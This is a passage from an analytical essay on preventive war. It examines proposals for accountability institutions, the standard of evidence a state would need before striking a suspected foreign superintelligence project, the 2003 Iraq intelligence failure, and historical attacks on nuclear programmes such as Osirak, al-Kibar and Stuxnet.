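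If the Council blocks an action, the proposing states can take their case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own accountability procedures before and after the action. A permanent member would then gain less from a cynical veto, because other states could act despite the veto. The argument for choosing democracies is that free media, independent courts and organised opposition make their governments' false claims easier to expose.

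Others proposed similar bodies at the time. Brookings' *Preventive war a useful tool* recommends regional organisations where they exist, because their members live with the good and bad consequences of an action. For threats that no regional organisation can handle, it recommends a coalition of like-minded states, perhaps democracies.

The fallback also removes one of the veto's protections. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who likened the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit because it stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. If a coalition authorised force against China or Russia after a veto, it would bypass this safeguard in the case where war would be most dangerous.

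### Lee's objection that the target has done nothing yet

Steven Lee's reply, *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), argues that a justification for preventive force must show how the target state can be morally liable to attack when its aggression is only expected. A state is liable in this sense if attacking it to avert a threat would not wrong it. Lee thinks Buchanan and Keohane never show that the target meets this condition. If he is right, their proposed institutions could improve decisions about whether to attack without giving anyone the right to attack.

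In the conference paper *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, Lee accepts that a state may strike first when its enemy has begun a course of action that leads almost irrevocably to an attack. He treats conspiracy the same way, because conspirators have taken a step toward carrying out their intention. In his view, a state may not strike first merely because it expects someone to form or act on a bad intention, or because a rival is growing more powerful.

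But conspirators can take their first step a year before the planned crime, and they can still change their minds. If they are already liable to arrest at that point, liability doesn't require an attack to be imminent or irrevocable. So the law of conspiracy supports Buchanan and Keohane on timing, though Lee is right that the target must have done more than become dangerous.

Buchanan and Keohane answered in a short article, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005). In a passage that Banta quotes, they defend the institutions as a way to "help ensure that the just war requirement of proportionality is satisfied" despite the risks of toppling a regime. This addresses how much harm the force does, but Lee's objection is about whether the target may be harmed at all. Buchanan met that objection more directly in 2007, arguing that force can be defensive when directed at people who are "wrongfully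 imposing a dire risk" on others, even if the attack is well in the future. On this view the wrong has already begun, because imposing such a risk is itself wrong.

Buchanan's answer depends heavily on the word "wrongfully". Every state with a large army imposes some risk on its neighbours, but most such states are not liable to be attacked for it. He therefore needs an account of which risks are wrongful, and a government that wanted to attack would interpret that account in its own favour.

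Lee also doubts that better procedures could make a permissive rule safe. One preventive attack sets a precedent for others and gives aggressors a pretext. States that come to expect such attacks may also strike first for fear that a rival is about to. He concedes that requiring permission from an international body might reduce these effects. But rules on the use of force often work because they draw a clear line, and any rule that allows some preventive attacks depends on disputed and easily biased judgments.

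The philosopher Henry Shue, whom Banta cites, disagrees with him about that. Shue criticizes the argument for preventive war but thinks the accountability scheme could help reduce mutual fear of surprise attack. A state that knew its rival had to make a public case first would have less reason to expect a sudden strike. But the publicity would also warn the target and give it time to move or hide what the attackers wanted to destroy.

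### Doyle's four standards

The political scientist Michael Doyle proposed a different test in his 2008 book *Striking First*. He also wants procedures before and after the act, but he offers more detailed standards for judging the threat. Banta summarises them:

- **Lethality:** how much harm the threat would do.
- **Likelihood:** how probable it is, judging by the target's announced threats, past aggression, power, ideology and type of government.
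- **Legitimacy:** whether the response meets traditional just war criteria such as proportionality.
- **Legality:** how far the target has broken the law, and how far the state considering force has tried to work within it.

Doyle calls his standards multiplicative, so a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on another. Buchanan and Keohane start from a threshold, a planned and massive wrong, and then rely on institutions to test the claim that it has been met. Doyle's standards are more flexible and give a decision-maker more guidance on what to look for. But, like the expanded idea of imminence, they would let a government offset weak evidence of a threat by describing the harm as enormous. His indicators of likelihood fit hostile governments but are of little use for judging the chance of an accident.

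Doyle replies to those who prefer a flat ban that states already act outside the Council, and by reflex, because the official rules give them no guidance. Standards and the prospect of a review would at least make them deliberate first. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many attacks the standards would prevent and how many they would encourage, which is unknown because no one has tried the system.

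### Whether the institutions could restrain anyone

Buchanan believes that powerful states would join the scheme because they need credibility and allies, and that weaker states would join to restrain the powerful ones. The philosopher David Luban likes the multilateral approach but points out that the institutions it requires do not exist and may not for a long time. Taken literally, Buchanan and Keohane's condition therefore rules out preventive force for now. A government cannot cite their article as support for a unilateral strike.

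Other critics think the scheme would fail even if states set it up. Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, argues that only a world sovereign could bind the participating states. That seems too strong, because states often keep agreements that no one can enforce. But they keep them less reliably when they think their survival is at stake, which is when they would most want to use preventive force. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough*, a review of Buchanan's book on the use of force, expects that incentives will encourage states to judge wrongly, especially about preventive war.

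Vinx, in *Institutionalizing the Just War*, makes a different criticism of Buchanan's later work. The norm that allows war only against an actual or imminent attack is a legal rule as well as a moral principle. A good legal rule can forbid some acts that would be right in isolation, because everyone is safer if states can rely on it. So even if a particular preventive war would be justified, it doesn't follow that the rule should change. Buchanan and Keohane could accept this and reply that they are proposing another rule, to be judged by its overall effects, but they would then have to compare the existing system with one that has never existed.

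### What follows a preventive war

Even a well-founded decision could lead to a disastrous occupation. Banta tests the scheme by imagining that the United States had followed it before invading Iraq in 2003. In his version, investigators have confirmed that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction and links to terrorists, much of the world accepts the American-led group as a coalition of democracies, and the United States has agreed to an impartial review. He then asks whether the aftermath would have been much better.

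He thinks not. Research on occupations suggests that securing a defeated country takes about 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents, which for Iraq meant more than 500,000 troops. The United States never had 200,000 there. Announcing a force of half a million in advance would have made the war look like conquest, so a government seeking approval would have had reason to plan for fewer. The looting that followed the invasion would probably still have happened. Nothing in the scheme would stop an occupier from repeating American mistakes either, such as disbanding the Iraqi army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work.

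Banta even doubts that the imagined war would have been better than doing nothing. In his worst case, terrorists eventually use Iraqi weapons against the United States, which then fights a defensive war. He thinks fewer people would probably have died that way than in the preventive war and its aftermath, which by one estimate killed half a million Iraqis. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the imagined terrorist attack could have killed almost any number of people.

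Banta argues more convincingly that the review gives governments little reason to plan well for an occupation. Reviewers judge whether the threat was real and the force proportionate, and a favourable judgment leaves the victors largely in control of what comes next. One could amend the scheme to require a funded occupation plan, but Banta suspects that supervising an occupation properly would need something close to a world government.

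The objection applies to wars that replace a regime. A strike on one building need not lead to an occupation, though it could lead to a larger war. Banta also allows that a nearly apocalyptic threat might justify preventive war even after discounting for uncertainty. He would treat this as a temporary exception to the ban rather than a reason to write a permissive rule.

### Democracies above other states

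Letting democracies override the Council would give them a power that other states lack. Christian Reus-Smit, a scholar of international relations, warned in 2005 that this would restore a formal hierarchy among states. The political theorist Peter Sutch objects that it gives some states "special governance rights" and so undermines the legal equality that helps restrain war. Doyle's standards raise a similar problem, because he discounts threats that liberal states might pose to one another.

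Democracies may well make better decisions on average. Their voters can punish leaders for losing a war or wasting money, but the people in the target country have no vote. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledged this in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* and concluded that the likely improvement in decisions did not justify the risks of a democratic coalition. The paper is about intervention against atrocities and coups, but the same doubts apply at least as strongly when the harm is only feared.

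By then they had developed a general test for the legitimacy of international institutions, the Complex Standard, first published in 2006. It distinguishes an institution's actual right to rule from the widespread belief that it has this right. If an institution has this right, the fact that it issued a rule is itself a reason to comply, apart from the rule's merits. An institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree about justice and need working institutions in the meantime.

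Three of the criteria concern conduct. The institution must not persist in serious violations of basic human rights, its practice must not grossly contradict its stated goals and procedures, and it must provide benefits that states could not get without it. The others concern information. The institution must supply reliable information that helps states coordinate, be open enough for others to hold it to account, and be able to revise its goals and methods. Karlsson Schaffer (2010) criticises the standard in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* and notes that it also requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The hierarchy objection therefore applies to the test as well as the coalition, since a government such as China's could withhold its consent without affecting the result.

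Buchanan and Keohane give the Security Council a mixed assessment. The Council negotiates in secret, no court can review its decisions, and permanent members face few consequences for misusing the veto. But it does not systematically violate human rights, and the best studies find that its peacekeeping works. They conclude that the Council is legitimate but does not have exclusive legitimacy. Because it has repeatedly failed to stop atrocities and is unlikely to reform, states are permitted to try to create a better institution for cases in which it fails to act. This conclusion does not entitle one state to act alone after a veto.

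A coalition of democracies might be better in theory, but other states would have to accept it. China and Russia would probably see it as a military alliance against them and stop cooperating on other problems. One of the two authors had attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing about an American proposal for a "concert of democracies", and the Chinese participants vehemently rejected it. Members of that concert would also have promised not to use force against one another, exempting themselves from the force they proposed to allow against others.

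### Consent in advance

Buchanan and Keohane therefore preferred a "precommitment regime". A democratic government would sign a contract authorising chosen states to intervene on its own territory if specified events occur, such as a massacre it cannot stop or a violent coup. The states would report the contract to the Security Council, which could cancel it by a procedural vote that no permanent member can veto. The government could withdraw at any time, but anyone who seized power by force could not withdraw on its behalf. The intervening states would still have to make their case beforehand and accept a review.

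A new democracy that did not fully control its army might sign to deter a coup. A government that feared a neighbour would invade on a humanitarian pretext might sign so that it could at least choose who would intervene. Buchanan and Keohane admit that the guarantors might still fail to come, but breaking a public commitment would do some harm to the guarantors' reputation.

Consent answers the hierarchy objection better than a democratic coalition does, because the country where the force would be used has agreed to it. The 2011 contracts protect governments that want help against violence that has begun or been threatened. But because they depend on consent, they give no authority to attack a country whose government never signed, which is the situation the 2004 scheme was meant to cover.

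## How strong the evidence of danger must be

Buchanan and Keohane would make a state present its evidence before using force and answer for its errors afterwards, but their scheme leaves open how much evidence is enough. State A suspects that a project in State B will build a superintelligence within a year and that its developers will lose control of it. To justify a strike, A has to establish four claims:

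1. The project exists at the scale A alleges.
2. It will reach the feared capability.
3. Its developers will lose control of the system, or its owner will use the system to dominate other states.
4. The result will be catastrophic.

Evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to the others. A satellite photograph of the data centre supports the first claim, but A can learn almost nothing from it about the third.

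The four claims are also less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's analysts think each claim is 80% likely if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Delaney uses the same method to judge whether MAIM will slow American AI development. He estimates a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then sabotages American projects effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down, which makes about 25% overall. A minister who heard a confident briefing on each of the four claims could easily miss that at least one of them was probably false.

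Loss of control and domination are separate routes to disaster, so A can count both towards the total risk.

### Whether the project exists at the alleged scale

A has the best chance of proving this claim, because large data centres use a lot of power and need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to tell from other buildings, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of open sources, and intelligence agencies may detect smaller sites.

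Finding a building doesn't establish what it is for. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Developers can also hide sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting one under the sea. Inspectors would struggle to find a hidden site with good security (Baker and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

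Sales records help, but they have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden project is therefore possible, but the missing chips are not evidence that B has one.

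### Whether it will reach the feared capability

During the Cold War, governments could count missiles. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that AI has no such visible indicators, because the important progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot inspect (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). She warns that states that cannot tell what a rival is doing will assume the worst.

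AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar criticism of MAIM. A government that watches chips, compute and data centres can make two opposite mistakes. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that China was racing to superintelligence. Or it might miss a better algorithm, which would not show up in satellite images. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed for considerably less money than comparable American models. Senior American officials said they were surprised.

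According to the commentary, progress might also be hard to track because it could come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow or be spread across many laboratories. A rival could also release false information to make its work look less advanced.

If AGI arrives gradually, as CNAS thinks it might, there may be no particular event to report, even with better spying. Some people propose that rivals should intervene at the point of recursive self-improvement, when AI systems speed up research on AI, but Delaney thinks this too would happen gradually.

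Without a clear event, judgments about the danger depend heavily on definitions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on a crisis over AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first state to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures.

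Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes. A could test B's released models for some of these abilities, but not the models that B's developers kept to themselves, which A would fear most.

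Delaney is more optimistic that a rival could observe a project's progress. He thinks even rapid progress would probably take months or years, long enough for a rival with good spies to notice, and that American companies' security is too weak to keep China out. AI Frontiers argues that Chinese laboratories would be harder to infiltrate. If A has a spy inside the project, it may know far more than other governments, but it will be reluctant to show them evidence that could expose the spy.

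### Whether control will fail or the owner will seek to dominate

Most evidence about control is inside the laboratory, in test results and in how developers respond to warning signs. Outsiders can see some of it when companies publish safety reports. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that companies were giving external testers a few days or weeks with a new model, but two years earlier had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to competition and partly to better procedures.

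Hasty testing is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish that the developers will lose control. Brundage also writes that researchers don't yet know how to understand or control advanced systems reliably. If he is right, A could steal every file in the laboratory and still not know whether the developers will lose control, because they don't know either. For the same reason, B cannot prove that its project is safe.

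To judge whether B would seek to dominate other states, A can study its leaders' speeches, military plans and past conduct, but the leaders may not have decided yet. If a private company is building the system, A also has to predict whether the government will take it over.

### Whether the result would be catastrophic

The political scientist James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AGI would let one great power dominate another. He thinks AGI is unlikely to enable either a first strike that disarms a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against that power's missiles. The attacker could not test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys or keep its command systems off outside networks. A nuclear-armed state would therefore remain safe from invasion even if its rival had a much stronger economy.

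If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed A has much less reason to fear domination. His argument is less comforting for states without nuclear weapons, and it does not address loss of control. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could lead to an attack.

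Loss of control of a superintelligence has no precedent, so A could not support its prediction with past cases. It would have to rely on theoretical arguments, experiments on weaker systems and expert judgment.

### How far experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away.

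The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from individual experts' own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies were predicting.

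Forecasts of AI progress differ even on a narrow question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answers as 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and 2037 for the public. Such forecasts also become outdated quickly. METR, which maintains the benchmark for these tasks, added a newer model to it before the survey closed.

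The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harm event by 2050. Such an event need not threaten humanity as a whole. Estimates of that larger danger differ most in an earlier project, for which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

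A government could find a qualified person to support almost any figure between those two, so quoting an expert who agrees with it should not be enough to make its case. But the disagreement does not justify ignoring the danger either. Giving both groups equal weight produces an estimate of about 10%, which is alarming for an event of that kind but far from proof. These estimates also concern AI in general over many decades, so they cannot establish that one project in B will lose control of its system next year.

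### How the case against Iraq failed

American intelligence agencies were confident in their assessments of Iraq's weapons. In an October 2002 estimate, they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and probably had stockpiles of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of its 2005 report to President George W. Bush, concludes that "these assessments were all wrong".

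The nuclear claim relied heavily on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes could have been used that way, but they also had the same dimensions and material as tubes in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Once they treated denials as evidence of concealment, almost nothing Iraq did could change their minds.

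Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officials seriously doubted him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council, but nobody told Powell. In the president's daily briefings, repeated reports on a topic seemed to confirm one another even when they came from the same source, and the short, striking headlines didn't convey any uncertainty.

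The analysts were partly reacting to an earlier mistake. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that its programme was far more advanced than they had thought. They then assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons and, in effect, required proof that it was not. An agency embarrassed by failing to foresee an advance such as DeepSeek's could overcorrect in the same way.

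The WMD Commission found that the analysts believed what they told the president and saw no sign that political pressure had changed their judgments. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the main judgments went beyond the intelligence behind them (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Its chairman, Pat Roberts, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised the war with accurate information (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*). When the committee published its last reports in 2008, his successor, Jay Rockefeller, accused the Bush administration of presenting unsubstantiated intelligence as fact (Federation of American Scientists, *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*).

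Honest leaders alone would not have prevented the mistake, because the analysts believed their own mistaken conclusions. A's government would need someone outside the agency that made the case to try to refute it.

AI would be an even harder case. Advanced chips, like the tubes, have harmless uses, and B's denials would be just as easy to dismiss as lies. After the invasion, investigators could at least search Iraq for the weapons, but they could learn little more from a ruined data centre than how large the project had been.

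### False alarms among suspected projects

An intelligence agency can be right about most projects and still be wrong about most of the ones it calls dangerous. Suppose that 10% of suspected projects are truly dangerous, and that the agency flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented. For 1,000 suspected projects, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
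|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 flagged projects, 80 (about 31%) are dangerous. A government that bombed every flagged project would hit 180 that are not dangerous and still miss 20 dangerous ones.

False alarms are numerous because harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. If only 1% of suspected projects were dangerous, instead of 10%, a flagged project would have about a 4% chance of being dangerous. At the original 10%, a flagged project would be 95% likely to be dangerous only if the agency wrongly flagged fewer than one in 200 harmless projects.

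A second source helps if it is independent. Suppose another agency, equally accurate, examines the 260 flagged projects and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would flag 64 of the 80 dangerous projects and 36 of the 180 harmless ones, so a project flagged by both agencies would have a 64% chance of being dangerous. If both agencies relied on the same informant, such as Curveball, the chance would stay at 31%.

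No one has built a superintelligence, so analysts cannot count how many projects like B's turned out to be dangerous or measure how often their warnings were correct. A precise probability in an intelligence report would therefore rest mostly on judgment.

### Whether huge stakes justify a lower standard of proof

A's government might accept all this and still want to strike. It could argue that the standard of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is so bad, while civil courts usually ask only which side is more likely to be right. By the same reasoning, if missing a dangerous project could kill everyone on Earth, A should tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing one. AI Frontiers describes how a frightened superpower could reason this way and conclude that retaliation might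 be less harmful than permanent domination by its rival.

Simple arithmetic makes the argument for a strike look overwhelming. Suppose that a strike would kill 1,000 people and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion. If A counts only expected deaths, it should strike whenever the chance that this would prevent the catastrophe is greater than one in 8 million. If the strike also carries a 1% chance of a war that would kill 100 million, the threshold rises to about one in 8,000. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is nearly ten times higher than that. On this count, even someone who accepted that estimate would have to favour a strike if they thought that one project accounted for all of the risk and that a strike would remove it.

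Critics reply that this argument would permit force in response to almost any fear. A state could use it to justify attacking a foreign virus laboratory, a scheme to alter the climate or a rival's nuclear programme, since each has at least a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in 2006 that Dick Cheney, the US vice president, had argued similarly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were a certainty.

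The arithmetic also depends on small probabilities that people cannot estimate well. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of about 750,000 depending on how respondents had to express it. A decision to kill people should not depend on estimates that vary this much with how the question is asked.

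Caution does not clearly favour striking either. Delaney describes one scenario in which sabotage escalates to nuclear war and another in which a state races to superintelligence unopposed. Someone who thinks control is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some strikes to secure that pause, while someone who expects a nuclear winter will want above all to avoid escalation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued more generally that a strict rule against taking risks forbids every option, including doing nothing.

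Demanding certainty would also be a mistake. The Hoover Institution notes that decision-makers can neglect unlikely but very damaging events, citing the many warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19. A government that waited for proof of what a superintelligence would do might get it only once the disaster had begun.

The more harmful and less reversible an act is, the more proof it should require. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* urges governments to plan for bad outcomes, and planning needs little evidence because a mistaken plan does little harm. The same is true of talks with B or a request to inspect the project. Bombing people at work requires much more evidence. The International Court of Justice has been strict about proof even when an attack has already happened. In 2003 it considered American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, which the United States had justified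 as self-defence after a mine damaged one of its warships. The court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and did not accept it as proof.

High stakes can reasonably lower the probability of danger that A requires before it acts, but they cannot make the danger more probable. Only evidence that A would be more likely to find at a dangerous project than at a harmless one can do that. In the example above, the agency was four times as likely to flag a dangerous project as a harmless one, so its flag raised the probability from 10% to 31%. If harmless and dangerous projects were equally likely to buy large numbers of chips, learning that B's project had bought them would leave the probability at 10%, however much harm a superintelligence could do.

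Early strikes delay a project most, so A may be tempted to act early, but that is also when A knows least about what the project will become. At present A has a suspicion about the system's capability and a general theory about loss of control. That is enough to justify pressing B for an inspection, but not firing missiles at B's engineers.

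## What earlier strikes and sabotage achieved, and whether they were justified

The closest precedents for a strike on a foreign AI project are the few attacks on foreign nuclear programmes. In the 2011 Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counted only three narrowly aimed attacks on nuclear sites, one of them in occupied Norway during the Second World War.

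| Operation | Who approved it | Deaths | Main damage | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, June 1981 | Israel's cabinet | Ten Iraqis and a French engineer | One reactor, not yet operating | Condemned the attack unanimously |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, September 2007 | Israel's security cabinet | Unknown | One reactor, nearly finished | No response |
| Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | Reportedly Presidents Bush and Obama, with Israel | None known | About 1,000 centrifuges | No response |
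| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Israel's government and President Trump | More than 1,000 in Iran, about 30 in Israel | Enrichment and conversion plants | Met, but adopted no resolution |
| War on Iran, from February 2026 | President Trump and Israel's government | Iran's supreme leader and many others, with thousands of casualties | Government, military and nuclear sites | Condemned Iran's retaliation against Gulf states |

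Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Israel has not joined the treaty, and most experts believe it has nuclear weapons.

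### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq the research reactor that Israel later bombed. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In December 1979, after becoming president, he ordered his scientists to build one, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

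Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, justified the raid as self-defence because, he said, the reactor would soon be used to make bombs to drop on Israel. He also said Israel had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He faced an election three weeks after the raid, and his critics questioned the timing.

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced varied widely. Even the most sophisticated bomb, which Iraq might not have been able to design, needs about 5 kilograms. Israel thought the reactor could make 8 kilograms a year, France 4, Iraq's own scientists 2 and the CIA 1. At those rates, Iraq would have had enough for one bomb within eight months to five years if nobody had stopped it. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely.

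Reiter argues that somebody would have stopped Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium for a weapon. French technicians worked there continuously and filed daily reports. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and use far more fuel than research required. France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

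After the raid, Saddam spent more on nuclear weapons and hid the work. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), a history that draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a weapon. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said in 2003 that the programme had grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. His figures warrant some caution, because Reiter shows that he has given differing accounts of other matters.

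Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer agree that the raid backfired but differ on what came before it. Reiter describes a 1979 order to build a bomb, while Braut-Hegghammer finds no weapons programme until after the attack. Both could be right if the order had produced little by 1981. In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq wanted the reactor to gain the know-how it would need if it later obtained a better reactor.

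The opposing view is that the raid worked. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, quotes a passage that credits the raid with ending Saddam's nuclear ambitions forever. That claim is clearly wrong, given what inspectors found in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, makes a better argument, which Reiter also reports. Pollack thinks a modest delay was enough, because it left Iraq without a bomb when the Gulf War came, and the inspections and sanctions that followed kept it from building one.

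Pollack's argument would also be stronger if inspectors were less reliable than Reiter supposes, and they did miss Iraq's secret programme throughout the 1980s. But Iraq ran that programme at undeclared sites, whereas Osirak was full of foreign technicians. Pollack's argument also depends on when Saddam invaded Kuwait, which nobody in Israel could have foreseen. If Saddam had waited a few years, the same raid might have led to a nuclear-armed Iraq.

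All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for Resolution 487. The Council called the attack a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also recognised every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and called on Israel to open its own facilities to inspectors, but it imposed no penalty.

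Lawyers were less united about the raid. Thomas and Sally Mallison concluded in 1982 that it was aggression, because Iraq had not attacked and Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Anthony D'Amato defended it in 1983, partly on the minority view that the UN Charter does not ban such brief raids.

Michael Walzer set out the moral case for the raid in 2002. The threat was not imminent, but Israel could attack the reactor safely only before it started up. This argument establishes at most that if Israel needed to attack, it had to do so then. If Reiter is right about the technicians and the fuel, Israel did not need to attack. Saddam's order to build a bomb does answer Lee's objection that the target of preventive force has done nothing yet, because on Reiter's account Saddam had already begun to carry out a wrongful plan.

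### Al-Kibar, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria. American and Israeli intelligence agencies had concluded that it was a reactor, built with North Korean help and close to operating. American analysts had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel.

President Bush therefore refused Israel's request to bomb the reactor. He proposed exposing it publicly and demanding that Syria dismantle it, with force as a last resort. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, feared that publicity would give Syria time to start the reactor, so he sent Israeli aircraft to bomb it. Reports that the raid killed North Korean workers remain unconfirmed.

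Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018. Syria cleared the site and denied that it had been building a reactor. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and its board referred Syria to the Security Council, which did nothing. No Arab government made a serious effort to have Israel condemned. Some lawyers have read this silence as acceptance, but other governments had little to judge when both the attacker and the victim were hiding the facts.

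Syria did not rebuild the reactor, so of all these attacks this one is the most likely to have ended a programme. Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that a state in the early stages of nuclear research may find rebuilding too expensive, especially if foreign suppliers become reluctant to help, whereas a state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. Iraq was also in the early stages in 1981, and it continued its programme. Syria fell into civil war less than four years after the raid, and the war might have ended its programme anyway.

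The justification was stronger here than at Osirak. Syria had concealed the reactor in breach of its duties to the IAEA, and the design was well suited to making plutonium. Defenders add that the Islamic State group later captured the area, but Olmert could not have known that would happen, so it shows only that the result was fortunate. The main objection is that Israel did not try the alternative its closest ally had proposed. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, also complained that nobody had given his inspectors the evidence before the strike.

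### Stuxnet, found in 2010

Stuxnet was a malicious computer program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of it that can sustain a nuclear reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed Stuxnet together, though neither government has formally admitted it.

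Iran said its uranium enrichment was peaceful, and American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that it had stopped work on designing a weapon in 2003. But from 2006 the Security Council repeatedly ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and Iran refused. Whoever attacked Natanz was at least targeting work that the Council had already ordered Iran to suspend, though it had not authorised anyone to use force.

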